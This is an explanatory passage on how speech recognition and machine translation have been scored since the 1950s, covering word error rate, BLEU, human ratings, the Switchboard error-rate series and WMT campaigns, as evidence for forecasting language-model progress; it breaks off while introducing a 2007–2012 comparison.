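# Speech recognition and machine translation as long-run evidence on progress in language tasks

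## What speech recognition and machine translation are, and how they are scored

Speech recognition systems convert spoken language into written words, and machine translation systems convert text in one human language into text in another. Both fields date from the first years of electronic computing. In 1952 a Bell Labs machine could recognise the ten digits when one particular person spoke them, and in 1954 researchers at IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a fixed set of Russian sentences into English. Both fields have since moved broadly from hand-built systems to statistical methods and then to neural networks, while research sponsors and conference organisers have continued to score the results on shared public tests.

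Speech recognition and machine translation have been scored for decades, so their histories offer evidence about where computers' improvement at language tasks comes from and whether it is steady or comes in jumps. People who forecast the progress of large language models, the very large neural networks behind current chatbots, have only a short run of scores for those models. How much they can learn from the longer records depends first on what the scores measure.

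### Word error rate

To score a speech recogniser, a person first writes down what the speaker actually said. This text is the reference. A program then lines up the recogniser's output with the reference and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. A wrong word counts as a substitution, a missing word as a deletion and an extra word as an insertion. The formula is

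word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose the speaker says "please send the small parcel today" and the machine writes "please lend small parcel to day". The output has two substitutions ("lend" for "send" and "to" for "today"), one deletion ("the") and one insertion ("day"). Four errors over six spoken words give a word error rate of 67%. That seems harsh for an output that a reader could nearly understand, and half of the errors come from one stray space. Insertions can also push the rate above 100%. If someone says "yes" and the machine writes "yes it is", the two extra words give a rate of 200%.

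Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe word error rate as the field's standard measure. They note that its main weakness is that it counts an error in "Tuesday" the same as an error in "of". Researchers broadly agree that a weighted measure would be better but have not found one that suits every use. Word error rate was also the main metric in the evaluations funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* by Huang, Baker and Reddy.

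The word error rate also depends on scoring conventions. Before counting errors, scorers usually normalise both texts: they remove "uh" and "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" as equal, and spell out "$100". The scoring program sclite, from the US standards institute NIST, accepts alternative references where the speech is ambiguous, so that "what are" and "what're" both count as correct, and it can treat a mumbled "the" as optional. The method of aligning the texts also affects the score slightly. Sclite has a faster alignment option that produces higher measured error rates, according to its documentation. Human transcripts can contain errors too. NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives a word error rate of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in one test collection.

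A word error rate depends on the test. Jurafsky and Martin list rates that good systems reached around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. People speak more slowly and clearly when reading aloud or talking to a machine than when talking to each other. A 5% error rate therefore means little unless we know who was speaking, to whom, and through what microphone.

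### BLEU

Translation has no single correct answer, so counting errors in this way does not work. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) adapted the idea of the word error rate to allow for legitimate differences in wording. It compares the machine's translation, called the candidate, with one or more human reference translations and counts the short word sequences they share. A sequence of n consecutive words is an n-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

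Two corrections keep a machine from scoring well with nonsense. The first is clipping: a candidate earns credit for a word only as often as a reference contains it. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect precision of 7/7 against the reference "the cat is on the mat"; with clipping it has 2/7. The second is the brevity penalty, BP, which lowers the score of translations that are too short. If c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference, BP equals 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The full score is

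BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference is "the committee will publish its report next week" and the candidate is "the committee will publish the report next week", which differs in one word of eight. Seven of the candidate's eight single words match, since the reference contains only one "the". Five of the seven two-word sequences match, as do three of the six three-word sequences and one of the five four-word sequences. The product of these four fractions is 1/16, and its fourth root is 0.5. The brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal, so one wrong word halves the score from 1 to 0.5. If the candidate also drops "next week", its precisions combine to 0.54, slightly more than before, although the translation has lost information. The brevity penalty of 0.72 lowers the score to 0.38.

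In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and often multiply the result by 100. Pooling matters because the BLEU score of a single sentence can be badly wrong. For example, "Next week the committee will publish its report" is a faultless translation but scores only 0.77 against the same reference.

For the same reason, human translators do not score 1. On a set of about 500 Chinese sentences, Papineni and colleagues found that one human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. More references give more chances to match, so BLEU scores are comparable only on the same test with the same references. Differences in how programs split text into words also make scores less comparable.

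The original case for BLEU rested on how closely it matched human ratings. Papineni and colleagues asked twenty people, none of them professional translators, to rate the output of three commercial translation systems and two human translators on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of ten English speakers who judged readability, and at 0.96 with those of ten bilingual judges. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each has only five points and the two humans stand well apart from the three machines, which by itself raises a correlation. BLEU's ranking of the three machines is better evidence, since it matched the judges' ranking even for two machines that were close together.

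Overlap scores such as BLEU do poorly at comparing different kinds of translation system and work best for testing changes to one system, according to *Machine Translation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). This weakness matters for a long-run record because translation methods have changed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), which compares the statistical translation era with the present one, adds that researchers noticed early on that a measure based on matching phrases might favour phrase-based systems. From 2003, developers also tuned statistical systems directly to raise their BLEU scores, which made BLEU a less independent check. Newer measures such as COMET avoid literal matching by using a neural network trained on past human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. These predictions correlate highly with human ratings, but most older results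 are in BLEU.

### Percentage points, relative error and logarithms

A word error rate cannot fall below zero and BLEU cannot rise above 1. Near these limits there is less room for improvement, and the same history can look like a slowdown or like steady progress depending on whether change is measured in absolute or relative terms. If an error rate falls from 40% to 20% in five years and from 20% to 10% in the next five, the gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, but each period removes half of the remaining errors. The error rate therefore follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances apart.

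The right way to read a change in score depends on the purpose. Someone who must fix the mistakes by hand cares about the number of errors left per page, which percentage points show directly. Relative error is better for judging whether researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate. Relative changes are less reliable for BLEU. A rise from 20 to 30 (out of 100) is a gain of 10 points or 50%, or a cut of one eighth in the distance to the maximum. But that distance is not error in the ordinary sense, because good human translators also score far below the maximum. The choice of scale also affects how large a sudden jump looks compared with the earlier trend.

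### Human ratings

Automatic scores are a substitute for human judgement, so evaluators of translation have always used human judges as well. The oldest approach is a rating scale. In one study for ALPAC, the committee whose 1966 report led to the collapse of US government funding for machine translation, raters scored three human and three machine translations of a Russian scientific article on two nine-point scales, one for intelligibility and one for informativeness. Later evaluators usually rate adequacy (how much of the source's meaning survives) and fluency (how natural the result sounds), on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 100.

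A translation can do better on one of the two qualities than on the other. In the BLEU experiment, one of the human translators was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. The English-speaking judges, who judged only readability, rated this person clearly below the native English translator, but the bilingual judges could not reliably separate the two translators.

Judges can also rank translations instead of marking them, by comparing two or more and picking the best. Ranking is easier than marking, but it only orders the systems present, so the rankings stay the same if every entrant improves equally from one year to the next. Saphra and colleagues recount that the rankings in translation competitions also often failed to form a consistent order, since judges could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

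A third approach is post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's output with as few changes as possible, and the score is the amount of change. Evaluators have also tested whether readers can answer questions about a text using only its translation. Both methods measure more directly how useful a translation is.

Human ratings depend as much on who does the rating as on the format. Saphra and colleagues cite work in which crowdworkers, hired online without translation training, agreed with experts less well than some automatic scores did. BLEU therefore cannot simply be checked against human ratings as if they were a fixed standard.

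### Rules, statistics and neural networks

The early translation systems were rule-based, meaning that linguists and programmers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules for each pair of languages. Schwartz's *The History and Promise of Machine Translation* describes three increasingly elaborate designs. The simplest replaced words or fixed expressions directly and made some changes to endings and word order. Transfer systems, which included the long-lived commercial system Systran, analysed the source sentence into a structure such as a syntax tree, converted that into a structure for the target language, and generated a sentence from it. A few groups tried to avoid the conversion by using an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is independent of any language, but none found a truly neutral one.

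The first speech recognition machines compared incoming sound with stored patterns. In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recommended adding knowledge at six levels, from acoustics up to meaning. The Hearsay system at Carnegie Mellon University had a separate module for each kind of knowledge.

The statistical method replaced expert rules with probabilities estimated from examples. Let x be the input, a recording or a foreign sentence, and y a possible output sentence. The system should choose the y with the highest probability given x, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, turns this into

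P(y|x) ∝ P(y) · P(x|y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". It is used because the probability of x is the same for every candidate y, so the system can ignore it. This is called the noisy-channel formula because it treats x as a version of y garbled by a bad line. P(y) is the language model, which measures how likely the sentence y is on its own. P(x|y) is the probability of the input x if y were the right answer.

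Suppose a recogniser must choose between "there is a train" and "their is a train". The sound might favour "their" by odds of 6 to 5. If the language model gives the first sentence a thousand times the probability of the second, the product still favours "there" by more than 800 to 1.

In speech recognition, P(x|y) came from a hidden Markov model. The recogniser divides the recording into short overlapping windows, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each to a list of numbers. The model assumes that these lists were produced by a hidden sequence of states, which correspond roughly to pieces of speech sounds. Each state has a probability of passing to the next and a probability of producing any given list of numbers, which systems usually computed from a weighted sum of bell curves called a Gaussian mixture. Training sets these probabilities from recordings and their transcripts,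 without anyone marking where one sound ends and another begins. Two laboratories independently applied hidden Markov models to speech around 1972, and the method dominated the field by the 1990s. Systems usually combined it with an n-gram language model, which estimates the probability of the next word from counts of short word sequences.

In 1988 an IBM group that had worked on speech recognition applied the same formula to translation, replacing the sound model with a probabilistic translation dictionary. The group's early models translated word by word. In the 2000s these were replaced by phrase tables, which are long lists of word sequences with their translations and probabilities. A computer extracts them from texts that exist in both languages. Schwartz gives two German examples, "das Buch" paired with "the book" and "spaß am" paired with "fun with the", the second of which is not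 a phrase in the grammatical sense.

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Neural networks entered speech recognition in hybrid systems, where a network replaced the Gaussian mixture that scored each slice of sound, but the hidden Markov model stayed. The encoder-decoder network was a bigger change because it estimates P(y|x) directly, with no separate language model or phrase table. One network, the encoder, turns the whole input into lists of numbers, and a second, the decoder, produces the output piece by piece, using what it has already produced. Attention, a mechanism researchers introduced for translation in 2014, lets the decoder draw on different parts of the input at each step. The Transformer of 2017 uses attention for nearly the whole network, so it can process all positions of a training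 sentence at the same time. It spread from translation to speech, and today's large language models use the same architecture.

### Data, compute and method

The inputs to such a system are data, compute and method. Data are the examples it learns from: transcribed speech, pairs of translated sentences and plain text. Compute is the arithmetic done to train it. Method includes the form of the model, the training procedure and the software that carries it out. Rule-based systems relied mainly on years of expert labour instead. Because data, compute and method depend on each other in several ways, the question of how much progress each one brought may not have a definite answer.

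The choice of method determines which data are useful. The noisy-channel formula needs translated sentence pairs only to estimate P(x|y). It can use any text in the target language to estimate P(y), including text that rule writers could not have used. Neural translation later made use of such text through back-translation. A system running in the reverse direction translates target-language text into the source language, and the resulting artificial pairs join the training set. Jurafsky and Martin cite an estimate that this yields about two thirds of the gain from the same amount of genuine translated text.

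Computing power limits which methods are practical. Hybrid speech systems existed by about 1990 and performed nearly as well as the standard ones. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they were too slow to train on the processors of the time, and one group had to design its own circuit boards for a network with a single hidden layer of 4,000 units. Hybrid systems overtook the standard ones only by 2012, after graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel, had made networks with many layers practical to train. That advance can be credited either to the method, which was more than twenty years old, or to the new hardware. More efficient software can also make up for limited hardware. Saphra and colleagues describe how an academic group with modest machines won the 2013 competition for translation into English, which large commercial systems had dominated for years, by using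 a more efficient program for handling large n-gram models.

An invented example shows what this does to the accounting. Suppose these are the word error rates of two methods on one test:

| | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 30% | 26% |
| New method | 31% | 18% |

The error rate falls by 12 points, from 30 in the top left to 18 in the bottom right. If the larger training set came first, it lowered the error rate by 4 points and the new method lowered it by another 8. If the method came first, it raised the error rate by 1 point and the larger training set then lowered it by 13. Both accounts are arithmetically correct, because most of the gain comes from combining the two. Seeing this requires all four error rates, but a yearly series of best results normally includes only the first and last.

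## Speech recognition error rates in public tests, 1988 to 2026

A yearly series of best results requires a fixed test, but the tests in speech recognition kept changing. From 1987, NIST scored recognisers on shared recordings for DARPA, and programme managers moved researchers on to harder speech as error rates fell. Of these tasks, Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, is the only one on which researchers have published results for long enough to form a usable series, and even that series mixes several tests.

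### From Harpy to the first shared tests

DARPA's first large speech programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and aimed to build systems that could follow connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy reached that goal in 1976. Unlike Hearsay, which was modular, Harpy combined sounds, words and grammar in one network of permitted sentences. It also introduced beam search, which *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* describes as the most widely used search technique for decades afterwards. A recogniser using beam search works through a recording step by step and keeps only the partial sentences that score close to the best one, so it doesn't have to compare the huge number of complete sentences that might fit the sound.

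Harpy's results should not be plotted on the same line as later ones, because the programme judged whether a system had understood a sentence rather than how many words it got wrong, and the sentences followed a narrow artificial grammar. The fastest machine available for everyday speech research had 4 megabytes of memory, enough only for tasks where few words could come next at any point.

DARPA's researchers planned a common test in the autumn of 1986 and held a first version in March 1987. The test used Resource Management, a set of read-aloud queries about naval ships with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The research company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, with a system it had trained on each speaker's voice. In the same year Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, trained on many speakers, recognised continuous speech from people outside that group. NIST's chart of the tests,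 *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, starts in 1988 and separates read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech.

### Why the tests became harder

Around 1992 the programme moved from naval queries to newspaper text read aloud, first from the Wall Street Journal and then from a wider set of business news. The vocabulary grew to 5,000 words, then 20,000, and then became unlimited. Reading aloud kept conditions well controlled, but the recordings had no hesitations, telephone audio, background music or competing noise, so a system could do well on them and still be useless for most real speech.

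Radio and television presented all of these difficulties. In a 1995 pilot test on a business radio programme, the best system had a word error rate of 27%. The organisers found this encouraging enough to collect a large body of broadcast news for further tests. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the best error rate on these tests fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. IBM's winning system was not reliably better than those from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. The best systems with no time limit needed about 2,000 hours to process one hour of news. With a limit of ten hours per hour of news, the best error rate was 16.1%.

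Telephone conversation was harder still. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007) lists broadcast news tests from 1996 to 1999 and telephone tests from 1997 to 2001. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a new series that combined both from 2002 and added meetings. The series covered only meetings from 2005 through its last round in 2009. NIST returned to speech recognition with a pilot in 2017 and a formal test in 2019, for what its *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations* calls "some of the most difficult acoustic conditions".

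Changing the task was sensible for research, since an easy test no longer separates good systems from better ones, but it makes results hard to compare over time. The best error rate rose from 13.5% on broadcast speech in 1998 to 19.3% on Switchboard in 2000 because the speech was harder to recognize. Sponsors also moved on while error rates were still falling, so the record does not show how far the methods of the time could have gone on each task.

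### The Switchboard series

The original Switchboard collection has more than 2,900 conversations among about 550 American speakers. The speakers were strangers talking about an assigned topic. For its March 2000 evaluation, NIST combined about two hours of Switchboard with a similar amount of CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) notes that CallHome is harder for machines partly because nearly all the training recordings are of strangers. *Deep Speech* (2014) labels the Switchboard part easy and the CallHome part hard. Most of the famous results are for the Switchboard part, which this table lists as the "2000 test".

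| Year | System | Method | Test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | First reported system | Statistical | Early Switchboard test | about 78% |
| 1995 | IBM | Statistical | Early Switchboard test | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge | Statistical | 2000 test | 19.3% |
| 2002 | Cambridge | Statistical | 2000 test, reused for development | 16.4% |
| 2002 | Cambridge | Statistical | Switchboard-1 part of the 2002 test | 19.8% |
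| 2004 | IBM | Statistical | 2004 telephone test | 15.2% |
| 2014 | IBM | Neural, hybrid | 2000 test | 10.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | Neural, hybrid | 2000 test | 8.0% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | Neural, hybrid | 2000 test | 6.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | Neural, hybrid | 2000 test | 5.8% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | Neural, hybrid | 2000 test | 5.1% |
| 2021 | IBM | Neural, encoder-decoder | 2000 test | 4.3% |

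The first row exaggerates the early progress. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) traces the 78% error rate to a 1993 experiment mainly intended to identify topics and speakers. Its developers trained the recogniser on only a small portion of Switchboard. Part of the fall to 43% therefore came from researchers starting to work seriously on the task.

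The 2000 row has a different weakness, because it shows the result of one exceptional team, and the best error rate can fall quickly while a typical laboratory's falls much less. On the two parts combined, Cambridge had an error rate of 25.4%, while the other four research sites ranged from 29.0% to 49.1%, according to NIST (2000). Dragon Systems also submitted the recogniser it had built for the 1998 evaluation. It scored 30.0%, about level with the new systems from AT&T, BBN and SRI.

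The two rows for 2002 come from the same Cambridge system and show how much error rates depend on the recordings. In the table, the best error rate rose slightly from 19.3% in 2000 to 19.8% in 2002, because the new test was harder. When Hain and colleagues ran their 2002 system on the Switchboard conversations from the 2000 evaluation, its error rate was 16.4%. That figure is somewhat flattering, since the team had used those conversations during development, but systems did improve between the two evaluations.

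The Cambridge system also shows how the statistical method progressed through a series of modest improvements. It adjusted the frequency scale for each speaker's vocal tract, which usually removed about 10% of the errors. It used a training method designed to reduce errors directly, and it adapted its sound models to each test speaker. It also combined the output of six versions of the recogniser. On the development set, the best single version had an error rate of 25.7% across all call types, and the combination had 24.2%. The system took about 320 hours to process an hour of speech.

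### The plateau and the neural years

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu et al., 2017) describes a "mid-2000s plateau of around 15%" on Switchboard. Researchers at the time also thought something was missing. In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009), an expert group set out to find research directions that could lead to "major paradigm shifts". But the plateau is less certain than it looks, because the 15.2% result from 2004 comes from a different test than the results around it, and NIST's main series no longer included telephone conversations after that year. With so few public results, small improvements would have been hard to see. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) makes the same point about gaps in other progress records, where improvements may have gone unreported.

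Error rates began to fall again after 2011, when researchers showed in a controlled comparison that deep neural networks beat Gaussian mixtures on Switchboard. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 several groups had reached 12 to 14% with much simpler systems than the winning entry of 2004. IBM's own system had an error rate of 8.0%, 23% below the company's previous best.

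As in the statistical years, the record-setting systems combined many components. IBM's 2015 recogniser joined a recurrent and a convolutional network. A larger n-gram language model then lowered its error rate from 9.3% to 8.8%, and further language models, including neural ones, lowered it to 8.0%. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.9% for the best single system and 6.2% for a combination of systems. A month later, Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported 5.8%, slightly below the error rate the company had measured for professional transcribers.

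The team attributed the 5.1% error rate of August 2017 to smaller improvements in all parts of the system. They added another type of network, used the whole preceding conversation to predict the next words, and enlarged the vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000. The larger vocabulary alone lowered the error rate on a development set only from 9.90% to 9.78%.

The 4.3% of 2021 came from a different design. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury combined four encoder-decoder networks. The best single network reached 4.5% with external language models. The researchers described their result as practically at the limit of the benchmark, and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) still gave 4.3% as the best published figure.

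The 2000 test has about 21,400 words, so the improvement from 5.1% to 4.3% amounts to roughly 170 words in the speech of 40 people. Most of those people also appear in the training data, and Tüske and colleagues adjusted their decoding settings on the test itself. To check that they had not merely fitted the system to this one test, they ran the same combination on six other telephone tests. Its error rate was higher on all six, at 6.8% on CallHome, 4.6% to 7.2% on four other sets, and 9.0% on a set of mobile phone calls. NIST's rules also let research systems use calls that people have already divided into segments, which can lower the error rate. A commercial recogniser normally has to find the segments itself.

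### How fast did errors fall?

If an error rate goes from E₀ to E₁ in n years, its average yearly fall is

1 − (E₁/E₀)^(1/n)

The error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.449, and its fifth root is 0.852, so errors fell by an average of about 15% a year. The next table shows the results of the formula for each phase, assuming the plateau lasted until 2011.

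| Period | Word error rate | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 78% to 43% | 26% |
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% |
| 2004–2011 | about 15% throughout | about 0% |
| 2011–2017 | about 15% to 5.1% | 16% |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 4% |

The neural years stand out because they followed a plateau. In relative terms, error rates fell only slightly faster than in the late 1990s, by 16% a year against 15%. In percentage points they fell more slowly, by 10 points in six years against 24 points in five.

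Averages over longer periods are rather misleading because they hide the differences between phases. From 1995 to 2021 the error rate fell exactly tenfold, an average of 8.5% a year. From 2000 to 2021 the average was 6.9%. No phase in the table had a rate close to 8.5%, so a forecaster who assumed that rate would have been wrong in nearly every phase. Forecasts based on shorter periods would have been no better. In 2011, extending the trend since 2000 would have given an error rate of about 13% for 2017, and extending the trend since 1995 would have given 10%. The actual figure was 5.1%. Extending the 2011–2017 trend would then have given 2.5% for 2021, well below the actual 4.3%.

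The test itself may also explain part of the slowdown after 2017. Ambiguous recordings and faulty reference transcripts account for some of the measured error. If, for illustration, 3 percentage points of error were impossible to remove, the avoidable error would have fallen from 2.1% to 1.3% in four years. That is a fall of 11% a year, compared with 4% for total error. At error rates this low, a small uncertainty about how much error is unavoidable changes the estimated speed of progress by a factor of two or three.

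Error rates fell at almost the same rate on CallHome, the harder part of the 2000 test, as on Switchboard, the easier part. Cambridge's error rate on CallHome in 2000 was about 31%, calculated from its combined and Switchboard scores. By 2021 IBM had reached 6.8%, an average fall of 7% a year. The long-run rate of improvement was therefore not limited to conversations between strangers on set topics, as in Switchboard.

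Systems trained on roughly the same amount of transcribed speech also improved. IBM's 10.4% error rate in 2014 and the 5.0% that Tüske and colleagues reported in 2021 both came from recognisers trained on only the 260 to 300 hours of the original Switchboard collection. The systems that reached 8.0% in 2015 and 4.3% in 2021 were both trained on about 2,000 hours. Error rates fell by about 10% a year in each pair. More transcribed speech therefore cannot explain the improvement within either pair, although the later systems also had better language models and much more computing power.

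Expert expectations were no more reliable than trend lines. In the early 2000s an IBM project aimed to cut errors by 25% every year on a mixed set of American conversations, a pace not sustained on Switchboard since the mid-1990s. Grace reports that the speech researcher Roger Moore argued in 2012 that progress was levelling off, with a floor of 20 to 50% for conversational speech. Switchboard error rates were already below that range, and by 2017 they were down to 5.1%. Saon and colleagues made a better forecast in 2015. Extrapolating from past results, they expected systems to reach human accuracy, which they took to be an error rate of around 4%, within a decade. IBM came close in six years. They also expected this to require several orders of magnitude more training data, but IBM's 2021 system used about the same 2,000 hours of speech as theirs.

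The Switchboard error rates also do not measure speed, which was as important to users as accuracy. Tüske and colleagues report that one of their single networks, which was less accurate than the combination, could transcribe an hour of speech in about seven minutes on one processor core. The Cambridge system of 2002 needed about 320 hours for the same amount of speech and made several times as many errors.

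### LibriSpeech and the tests of 2025–26

Switchboard requires a paid licence, and most researchers now use LibriSpeech, a free alternative released in 2015 that contains about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading books aloud. Its creators reported a word error rate of 5.5% on the part with the clearest recordings. By 2020 researchers at Google had reached 1.4%, helped by a further 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobook recordings. The error rate therefore fell by 24% a year, faster than on Switchboard at any time since the mid-1990s. Jurafsky and Martin also list 1.4% for audiobooks in 2023 and 2024, so the rate has barely changed since 2020.

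With LibriSpeech, the field returned to read speech, which DARPA's programme managers had dropped in the 1990s because it was too easy. A recogniser can do extremely well on LibriSpeech and still fail in a noisy room. This became harder to ignore after systems such as OpenAI's Whisper (2022), which its developers trained on a very large and varied collection of web audio and tested on collections not used in training.

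The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, addresses this problem by averaging word error rates over several English collections, including LibriSpeech and recordings of meetings and companies' earnings calls. In July 2025 the leading entry was Canary-Qwen, from the chip maker Nvidia, with an average of 5.6%. It joins a network that processes sound to Qwen, a large language model, which then writes the transcript. Other leading entries used the same design, which gave the lowest average error rates that year but ran more slowly than systems with simpler decoders. The ranking changes often, so 5.6% may no longer be the lowest average in 2026.

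The leaderboard's average also combines very different error rates. Canary-Qwen's error rate was 1.6% on the clear part of LibriSpeech but about 10% on meetings and earnings calls. The average is therefore not a valid continuation of the Switchboard series, even though it happens to be close to the Switchboard results of 2016 and 2017.

Researchers no longer learn much from several older tests. Resource Management and the read newspaper tests went out of use as sponsors moved on. The clear part of LibriSpeech is saturated, meaning that the remaining differences between good systems are too small to be informative, and the Switchboard part of the 2000 test is at or near that point. Systems still have plenty of room to improve on harder speech. When Microsoft announced its 5.1% error rate in 2017, it listed noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech and languages with little training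 data as unsolved problems. The 25.5% error rate that Jurafsky and Martin give for dinner parties is more than five times the Switchboard record.

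## Translation scores and human ratings in public tests, 1954 to 2026

Machine translation has no test like Switchboard, on which speech researchers published results for more than twenty years. Shared translation tests began in the early 1990s, almost four decades after the first public demonstration of machine translation. The main annual campaign has used new sentences every year since 2006. The results are therefore a collection of short comparisons, and joining them into one series takes more assumptions than it does for speech recognition.

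### The 1954 demonstration and the ALPAC report

Interest in machine translation grew out of a memorandum that Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation circulated in 1949, which suggested treating translation as a form of code-breaking. According to Schwartz, Weaver thought perfect translation almost certainly unattainable but expected machines to manage with "only X percent 'error'". He gave no number for X, and nobody had a way to measure it. In 1951 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the first person to work on machine translation full time, explained why a percentage could mislead. He argued that a dictionary covering 90% of a text's vocabulary is not enough because the missing words are the least predictable and carry much of the information.

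In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a translation program with a dictionary of about 250 words and six rules of grammar. Its builders had chosen the Russian sentences in advance, so the demonstration did not show how well the program would translate others. Newspapers still reported it as a resounding success, and the publicity helped bring in substantial federal funding. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, suggested that machines might translate important kinds of text within three to five years.

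By 1964 machines still could not replace human translators, and the agencies that had paid for the research asked the US National Academy of Sciences for an assessment. In 1966 the academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future and found that the government had no shortage of translators. It recommended spending on tools for human translators, basic research in computational linguistics, and better ways to evaluate translations. US government funding for machine translation almost stopped and stayed low for more than a decade.

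The ALPAC report is better evidence about cost and usefulness than about the rate of progress, since nobody had run older and newer systems on the same texts. Development continued after the funding cuts. The US Air Force began using Systran in 1970, and Canada's METEO system began translating weather bulletins in the late 1970s. But regular public testing was not required for either system, so there are no comparable scores for the quarter century after ALPAC.

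### The DARPA and NIST tests

DARPA returned to translation in the early 1990s and funded three projects with different methods: IBM's statistical system Candide, the knowledge-based Pangloss, and Dragon Systems' Lingstat, which mixed rules and statistics. Between 1992 and 1994, DARPA tested them and commercial systems such as Systran on newspaper articles translated into English. Raters judged adequacy by comparing each output with a professional translation and judged fluency from the English alone. They also answered comprehension questions.

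The tests took place during a dispute over whether translation should be based on rules or statistics. Mitchell's *Whether Something Works* describes a mock-medieval debate at a 1992 conference in Montreal, where the organisers asked each speaker to defend the other side. Ron Kaplan, speaking for statistics, argued that developers could judge a system by comparing its behaviour with that of people, without understanding how it worked inside. Mitchell objects that the evaluation schemes of the time compared machines with machines, while developers expected users to learn to work with "crummy" output. This criticism applies only partly to DARPA, whose raters also scored professional translations. It fits later campaigns better, because their judges ranked systems against each other, and a system can come first in such a ranking and still be of little use.

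BLEU made testing much cheaper. From 2002 NIST held regular evaluations for DARPA, mainly of news translated from Chinese and Arabic into English, and provided four reference translations for each sentence. Google's statistical system came first in both languages in 2005. DARPA's next large programme, GALE, relied on post-editing instead of BLEU to score systems.

### WMT and its changing tests

Researchers, rather than a funding agency, started the longest-running campaign. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025), a set of anniversary slides, dates the idea of an open evaluation to 2004. A 2005 workshop on learning translation from parallel texts (texts paired with their translations) included a first shared test, whose organisers scored entries with BLEU on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The first Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation followed in 2006 and covered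 translation between English and each of Spanish, German and French. Its participants already used very different methods. Systran had a rule-based system, while Microsoft, NTT and two Spanish universities each had a different kind of statistical system. The workshop became annual and, from 2016, a conference, but kept the abbreviation WMT.

WMT's organisers commission a new test set every year, which keeps the answers out of the systems' training data. Leaked answers are a serious risk for systems that learn from large amounts of web text. But with a new test each year, a change in score can come from the systems or from the test sentences. Speech researchers could separate the two by running one system on an old and a new test, as Cambridge did in 2002. Most WMT entrants have a result on only one year's test.

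BLEU scores from different campaigns are even less comparable. NIST used four reference translations and WMT usually has one, so the same translation will normally score higher under NIST's rules. Scores on the same WMT test can also differ because of tokenisation, the way a program splits text into units before counting matches. If a program splits "long-term" into "long", a hyphen and "term", a correct translation earns three matches instead of one. In 2018 Matt Post found that common choices of this kind could change a BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points on the 100-point scale. He released a standard scoring program, sacreBLEU, to remove these differences, but many earlier papers had not reported their choices.

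Human judgement could have been a steadier measure, but from 2007 WMT's judges ranked translations instead of scoring them. Each judge saw a source sentence, a reference translation and five machine translations, and put the five in order. Rankings hide any improvement that all the systems share. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) points out that a system can also gain from being compared, by chance, with weak outputs. The method was also labour-intensive. In 2013, collecting about 62,000 pairwise comparisons took 361 hours of work. Even so, the judges were inconsistent, and expert judges often contradicted their own earlier choice when they saw the same pair again. *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (2012), by the same group, had already raised this problem.

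### Measuring five years of progress

Graham and colleagues (2014) estimated how much translation improved between 2007 and 2012. They took the best system from the 2007 and 2012 WMT campaigns for each of seven language pairs: German, French and Spanish in both directions with English, and Czech into English. They left out English into Czech because too few raters responded.

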